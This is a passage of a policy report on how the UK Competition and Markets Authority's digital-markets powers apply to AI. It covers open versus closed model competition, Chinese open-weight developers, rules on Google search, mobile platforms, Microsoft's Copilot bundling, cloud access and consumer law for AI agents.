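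Kimi K3 put more pressure on the leaders than earlier open models had, but it was not a cheap substitute. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5, but the two closed models scored higher and were more than twice as fast. Grok 4.5, a closed model slightly less capable than Kimi K3, cost $640.

The lag between open and closed models has been fairly short throughout. Nagle and Yue measured how long the best open model took to match the best closed one on a test of advanced science, and found that the average fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025. Epoch AI, which combines many tests, estimated a lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. That one-month difference is small enough that it could reflect which company had released a model recently.

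However, four months is a long time in this market. In July 2026, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models that were not on it six months earlier. A closed model with a four-month lead may therefore earn much of its revenue before an open model catches up.

The lag is also longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months for cyberattacks and about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* adds that public tests seem to miss many of the leading firms' most impressive improvements. If so, customers who choose the expensive model may have noticed improvements that the scores don't reflect.

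### Depending on Chinese developers

The most capable open models now come mostly from China. The four open-model developers that Vercel lists are DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Databricks, an American data company that tracks the models its business customers use, names only three developers in its chart of open models, all of them Chinese. In 2024 the CMA had worried that good open models depended on a few rich firms, most of them American. There are now more suppliers, but the best are all subject to the Chinese government.

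US controls on exports of AI chips to China have probably made these developers more efficient but also held them back. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes the low cost of Chinese training to better model design rather than cheaper computing, and suggests that scarce chips may have forced engineers to be more efficient. But Interconnects reports that Chinese developers constantly complain about a lack of computing power. After launching Kimi K3, Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers because it could not meet demand. Nobody knows how fast these companies would have progressed with unlimited chips. The controls may have slowed them even if their lag behind American developers has stayed roughly steady, because they might otherwise have caught up.

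The chip controls may limit a developer's own hosting of a model more than other companies' use of its weights. A British company, for example, can run Kimi K3 on chips in Britain or America even if Moonshot, its developer, has none to spare.

It is uncertain how long Chinese developers will keep publishing their best work. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to model why companies release their weights, and estimated that the immediate benefits cover less than half the cost. Developers must therefore expect some later reward, and they may stop if it doesn't come. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* raises two other possible sources of support. Chinese industrial policy may help pay for the models, and developers may save money by training on the answers of closed American models, a method called distillation. Either source could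 disappear for reasons unrelated to British customers.

Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed. According to Epoch AI's records, customers can use Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, although Alibaba publishes the weights of other Qwen models. British firms faced much the same risk with Meta, that a developer of open models would keep its strongest ones closed.

Privacy depends heavily on where the model runs. A business that uses DeepSeek's own API sends its data to DeepSeek, but one that runs the weights itself or uses a British host does not. Nagle and Yue met people who thought a foreign model might send their questions abroad even when it ran on local machines, which they considered a misunderstanding. A buyer should still test the model for hidden faults and political bias.

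Relying on American closed models also carries political risk. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable on Vercel's gateway for three weeks in June 2026 because of an export-control suspension. A British company with its own copy of an open model could have kept working through a similar interruption, whichever country the model came from. It would be more exposed when it needed the next version, and might then switch to Mistral or an American open model and accept somewhat lower quality.

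It is hard to say how many British firms are in this position. Neither Vercel nor Nagle and Yue report figures for Britain, and Open Loop surveyed its 14 UK organisations before DeepSeek released R1. The large cloud companies could supply much better figures, and the CMA would need those figures to judge how easily British customers could leave a closed supplier.

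## Google, Apple and Microsoft under the 2024 digital markets law

The CMA's six principles for foundation models were advice, so it could not fine a company for ignoring them. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA impose binding rules on very large firms. Since this part of the Act came into force in January 2025, the CMA has applied it to Google's search engine and to Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, and has proposed applying it to Microsoft's business software. Some of the resulting rules cover AI services, but none is about the release of models.

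### How the Act works

The CMA must first designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a particular digital activity, such as running a search engine. It normally has nine months to investigate, and the Act sets four conditions:

- The activity is linked to the UK.
- The firm's group has annual turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.
- The firm has substantial and entrenched market power, which the CMA judges by looking at least five years ahead.
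- The firm has a position of strategic significance, for example because many other businesses rely on the activity.

The five-year forecast is difficult where AI is involved. When the CMA designated Google in search, ChatGPT was not yet three years old.

Designating a firm lets the CMA impose conduct requirements, which are rules about how the firm carries on the designated activity. Designation does not establish that the firm did anything wrong (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the law requires each rule to be proportionate, fit a closed list of permitted types and serve at least one of three objectives: fair dealing, open choices, and trust and transparency. The CMA must also consider the likely benefits to consumers.

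These objectives closely match three of the CMA's principles for AI. None of the objectives corresponds to "diversity", the principle that mentions open models. The CMA could still make a rule that indirectly promotes diversity, but it would have to justify the rule on other grounds.

If a firm breaks a conduct requirement, the CMA can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and add daily fines if the breach continues. The Act also gives firms a defence if their conduct benefits users more than it harms competition and the benefit could not be achieved without it. A phone maker might use this defence if it refused to let a rival's AI assistant read private messages. The CMA would then have to decide whether security required the refusal, a question similar to those it left to others in its review of foundation models.

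| Activity | Position in early December 2026 | Treatment of AI | Main principles served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's general search | Designated, with three rules imposed and a fourth proposed | Covers AI features in search, but not the Gemini assistant | Fair dealing, transparency, choice |
| Apple's and Google's mobile platforms | Designated, with voluntary commitments | Developers can ask for access to some functions of Apple's devices | Choice, fair dealing |
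| Microsoft's business software | Designation proposed | The CMA is examining whether rivals can compete with Copilot | Choice, fair dealing |
| Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services | No SMS investigation, but voluntary changes | Covers computing power that AI developers may rent | Access |

### Publishers and Google's AI search

The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews, which are generated summaries in search results, and AI Mode, which lets people search by conversation.

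To appear in Google's search results, a website has to let Google's crawler, the software that collects web pages, read its content. Google could also use that content in its AI products, and publishers told the CMA that they had too little control over this. Under a rule the CMA imposed on 3 June 2026, Google must let publishers withhold their content from generative AI while staying in ordinary search, and may not rank them lower for doing so.

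The rule covers Google's use of content to train a model, to fine-tune one, or to "ground" an answer, which means giving the model relevant pages when somebody asks a question. The CMA's first proposal left out fine-tuning for AI features in search. Publishers objected that Google could get around the rule by fine-tuning a model on pages it was no longer allowed to use for grounding, and the CMA then included this kind of fine-tuning.

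The publisher rule covers content Google collected for search wherever Google uses it, so it also applies to the Gemini assistant and to Google's API for businesses, even though Gemini is outside the designation. Google must also attribute material clearly in its AI search features and give publishers figures on how people engage with it there.

The main duties took effect on 3 December 2026 and last until October 2030 (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*). Google had told the CMA that it would need nine months to let publishers opt out page by page within search (PPC Land, *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*).

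The publisher rule mainly serves fair dealing and transparency, but it also affects access to data. The CMA expected it to help rival AI services compete with Google on more equal terms. The rule takes an advantage away from Google but gives no data to anyone else, so a small developer of open models still has to collect or buy its own. Publishers with a stronger bargaining position may also charge more for their data.

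On 17 June the CMA imposed two more rules on Google. The first, set out in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank ordinary search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. The second is meant to help people take their search data to a different service.

### AI assistants on the choice screen

A choice screen asks people which search service they want as their default. In June 2025 the CMA was considering whether such screens should include AI assistants, and it published its plan in January 2026. OpenAI, in *Proposal for conduct requirements* (2026), welcomed the CMA's plans but asked for more precision and for eligibility criteria that looked further ahead. Others objected, doubting that an assistant could handle searches by people who just want to reach a particular website.

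The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, wanted AI assistants kept off the screen while Gemini was outside the designation. AI assistants send publishers few visitors, and the association feared that the screen would move people from Google, where publishers could now opt out, to services that ignored publishers' wishes. The worry is reasonable, but excluding every assistant would also have protected Google from its newest competitors.

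On 23 September 2026 the CMA (2026) published a revised plan that would allow AI assistants onto the choice screen if they attributed publishers' content fairly and met other criteria, including technical and security requirements. People would see up to 12 services when they first used an Android phone or opened Chrome, and would get a reminder every year. They could try a new service for at least a week before committing to it.

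AI assistants are not guaranteed a place on Google's search screens under the CMA's plans. Koopman (2026), in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans*, reported that the CMA still had to define an eligible AI provider, and that each service would then have to qualify. The CMA published the responses to its consultation on 26 October and expected to decide by the end of the year.

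The plan supports the principle of choice and does not distinguish between open and closed models. A start-up could qualify with an assistant built on downloaded weights, but it would still have to meet the security requirements and persuade people to choose its assistant over ChatGPT, which most of them have heard of.

### Phones and tablets

The CMA designated Apple and Google in mobile platforms in October 2025, but it has relied more on promises there than in search. According to Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*, it accepted voluntary commitments from both companies on 10 February 2026. They promised to be more open about how they review and rank apps and how they use developers' data. The commitments also give developers a way to ask Apple for access to functions in its phone and tablet software.

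This kind of access could matter a great deal to a company with an AI assistant. An assistant that can't read a calendar or be started by voice is at a disadvantage to Apple's own, however good its model is. But companies have only a right to ask for access, with no guarantee of getting it. Because the commitments are not conduct requirements, the CMA would probably have to impose a requirement before it could fine either company for breaking them.

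A developer whose small open model runs on the phone itself can do without cloud companies, but not without the phone's operating system.

### Microsoft and Copilot

The CMA opened its investigation of Microsoft on 14 May 2026 and on 16 October proposed to designate it. The proposal covers operating systems for personal computers, office software, security software, server operating systems and a common type of database. The CMA says more than 15 million people in the UK use Microsoft's business software at work.

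*Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the CMA attributed Microsoft's strength to the barriers to customers switching. The CMA now plans to examine whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether other providers have "a level playing field" against Copilot. The CMA had similar concerns in April 2024.

Bundling can cancel out the advantage of a cheap open model. Suppose Microsoft charges £30 per employee each month for office software that includes an assistant, and a start-up offers a rival assistant, built on open weights, for £5. An employer that already buys the Microsoft software would pay the £5 on top of the £30.

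| What the employer can buy | Monthly cost per employee with Microsoft's assistant | Monthly cost per employee with the start-up's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Only the full package | £30 | £30 + £5 = £35 |
| The office software alone for £22 | £30 | £22 + £5 = £27 |

If the employer can only buy the full package, the start-up's customers pay £5 more than they would for Microsoft's assistant alone. If Microsoft sells the software separately for £22, they save £3. A better open model might let the start-up cut its price from £5 to £3, but its customers would still pay extra under the bundle. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) complained to the CMA that many of Microsoft's licences came with free access to Copilot Chat, which makes it even harder for a rival to compete on price.

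Bundles can also be good for customers, because a single package is simpler to buy and manage. Microsoft says that Copilot works alongside competing services and that customers choose its products because they are good value. Microsoft also objected that the proposed designation was too broad. Google supported the designation, but it sells competing office and cloud services and stands to gain from it.

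The consultation "outcome" that the CMA posted on 2 December contained only the responses it had received. The CMA had not yet designated Microsoft, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) page gives a deadline of 13 February 2027. Even if the CMA designates Microsoft, it must propose and justify each rule separately, so Microsoft may not have to change its bundles for some time.

### Cloud computing and the access principle

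Under the access principle, developers should have ready access to computing power. The principle's best test so far is the CMA's investigation of the cloud market, which ended in July 2025. The inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK customers' cloud spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. It also objected to Microsoft's terms for licensing its software for use on rival clouds. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) summarises that finding as limited customer choice and reduced competition.

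The inquiry group recommended that the CMA prioritise SMS investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls this "a surprise move". The CMA chose instead to investigate Microsoft's business software, which would let it deal with the licensing problem. It accepted voluntary changes from both companies on making their services work with others and on egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud.

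The benefit of lower egress fees depends on how much data a customer moves. The furniture shop's assistant handles 1 billion tokens a month, or about 4 gigabytes of text. At an assumed fee of 9 cents per gigabyte, moving a month's text to another cloud would cost the shop 36 cents. Moving the roughly 2,800 gigabytes of Kimi K3's weights would cost around $250. A developer moving 500,000 gigabytes of training images would pay $45,000. Egress fees therefore hardly affect a business that wants to use an open model for text, but they may keep a developer with a large data set on one cloud.

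The CMA has since found these steps insufficient. According to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it thought in October that further action could improve choice. In November it asked developers about two technical obstacles: the systems that control who may use which cloud service, and Kubernetes, a tool for running software across many computers. If these work differently on each cloud, an engineer may have to rebuild part of a product to move it.

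All this should make it easier to switch cloud providers, but it doesn't guarantee small developers access to scarce AI chips or stop a cloud company from serving its own model developers first. The CMA's access principle covered both problems, but the CMA has no binding rule on either. A start-up gains little from switching if the new provider has no chips to spare.

### Consumer law and AI agents

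The 2024 Act also strengthened the CMA's consumer powers. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide without going to court whether a business has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. These powers apply to firms of any size. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that the CMA had opened 20 cases by October 2026 and had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April 2026.

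In July 2026 the CMA began a consumer investigation into whether Microsoft had clearly informed households about changes to their Microsoft 365 subscriptions, including the addition of its AI assistant, Copilot. The CMA's separate investigation into business software may help rivals sell their own assistants.

The CMA also published guidance on AI agents in 2026, which applies existing consumer law to them and creates no special rules. A business must treat customers fairly, tell them what they need to know and use fair terms, whether or not it uses an AI agent.

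Meta's launch of Muse, a personal AI agent, on 24 November 2026 was an early test. That day, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must explain the risks of giving an agent access to personal information or freedom to act. It also said that people must be able to control the agent easily, and that the contract should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had told the CMA about the launch several weeks earlier and had changed its terms to make them fairer. The CMA did not publish the old and new terms side by side, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the CMA achieved.

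This is how the CMA applies its principles of transparency and accountability, and it covers some safety problems, such as an agent that spends a customer's money without clear permission. It works best when a known company supplies the agent. Someone who downloads free model weights and sets up an agent at home may have no supplier to complain about.

### Pressure to favour growth

As the CMA began using its new powers, the government pressed it to do more for economic growth. In January 2025 ministers replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. In May they issued a strategic steer, a formal statement of priorities that the CMA considers but does not have to obey. In it, they asked the CMA to support growth and investment, to use its digital powers flexibly and proportionately, and to take account of what authorities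 in other countries were already doing.

Ministers argued that slow or unpredictable regulation puts companies off investing in Britain. Negotiation can also produce results sooner. Amazon and Microsoft announced their cloud changes in March 2026. An SMS investigation would have taken up to nine months before the CMA could impose its first rule. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, takes a similar view, and its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) commends the CMA for deciding against a further SMS investigation.

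Critics replied that competition itself drives growth, because it gives new firms a way into the market and established ones a reason to improve. Some also thought it unwise to appoint a former Amazon executive while the CMA was investigating Amazon's cloud business. In 2026, Macfarlanes asked whether the CMA was using its new powers too little.

The record partly supports both sides. The CMA has designated two of the world's largest companies, imposed three rules on Google and moved against Microsoft, so the government has not stopped it from acting. On cloud computing, though, it turned down its own inquiry group's recommendation and found six months later that the companies could do more. That fits the critics' account, but it doesn't show that the steer or the new chair caused the decision. The CMA may have thought that Microsoft's licences mattered more.

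### What open models gain

None of these measures requires, protects or funds the open release of models. Google could stop publishing the weights of its Gemma models without breaking any of the rules on search. Meta has no designation, and nothing in the Act prevented it from keeping Muse Spark's weights private. The CMA has no budget for training models.

The measures may still help businesses that build on open weights. A choice screen could show their assistants to people who would not have looked for them, and rules on bundling could let them pass on their lower costs as lower prices. But closed developers such as OpenAI would get the same opportunities and are better known. The income would also go to the product's seller, who may not have trained the model. A start-up that does well with an assistant built on Mistral's free weights may owe Mistral nothing, so easier access to customers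 gives developers only a weak reason to keep releasing open weights.

The Act could do somewhat more if the CMA designated a company in the supply of foundation models. The rules it permits include requirements for fair terms, reasonable notice of changes and limits on discrimination between customers. A designated developer might then have to warn businesses before withdrawing a model, or offer them its API on terms as good as those its own products get. The list does not expressly include a duty to publish weights. Many developers of open models are also too small to meet the Act's turnover test, so rules for the largest firms could make customers less dependent on those firms but could not require smaller developers to release their models.
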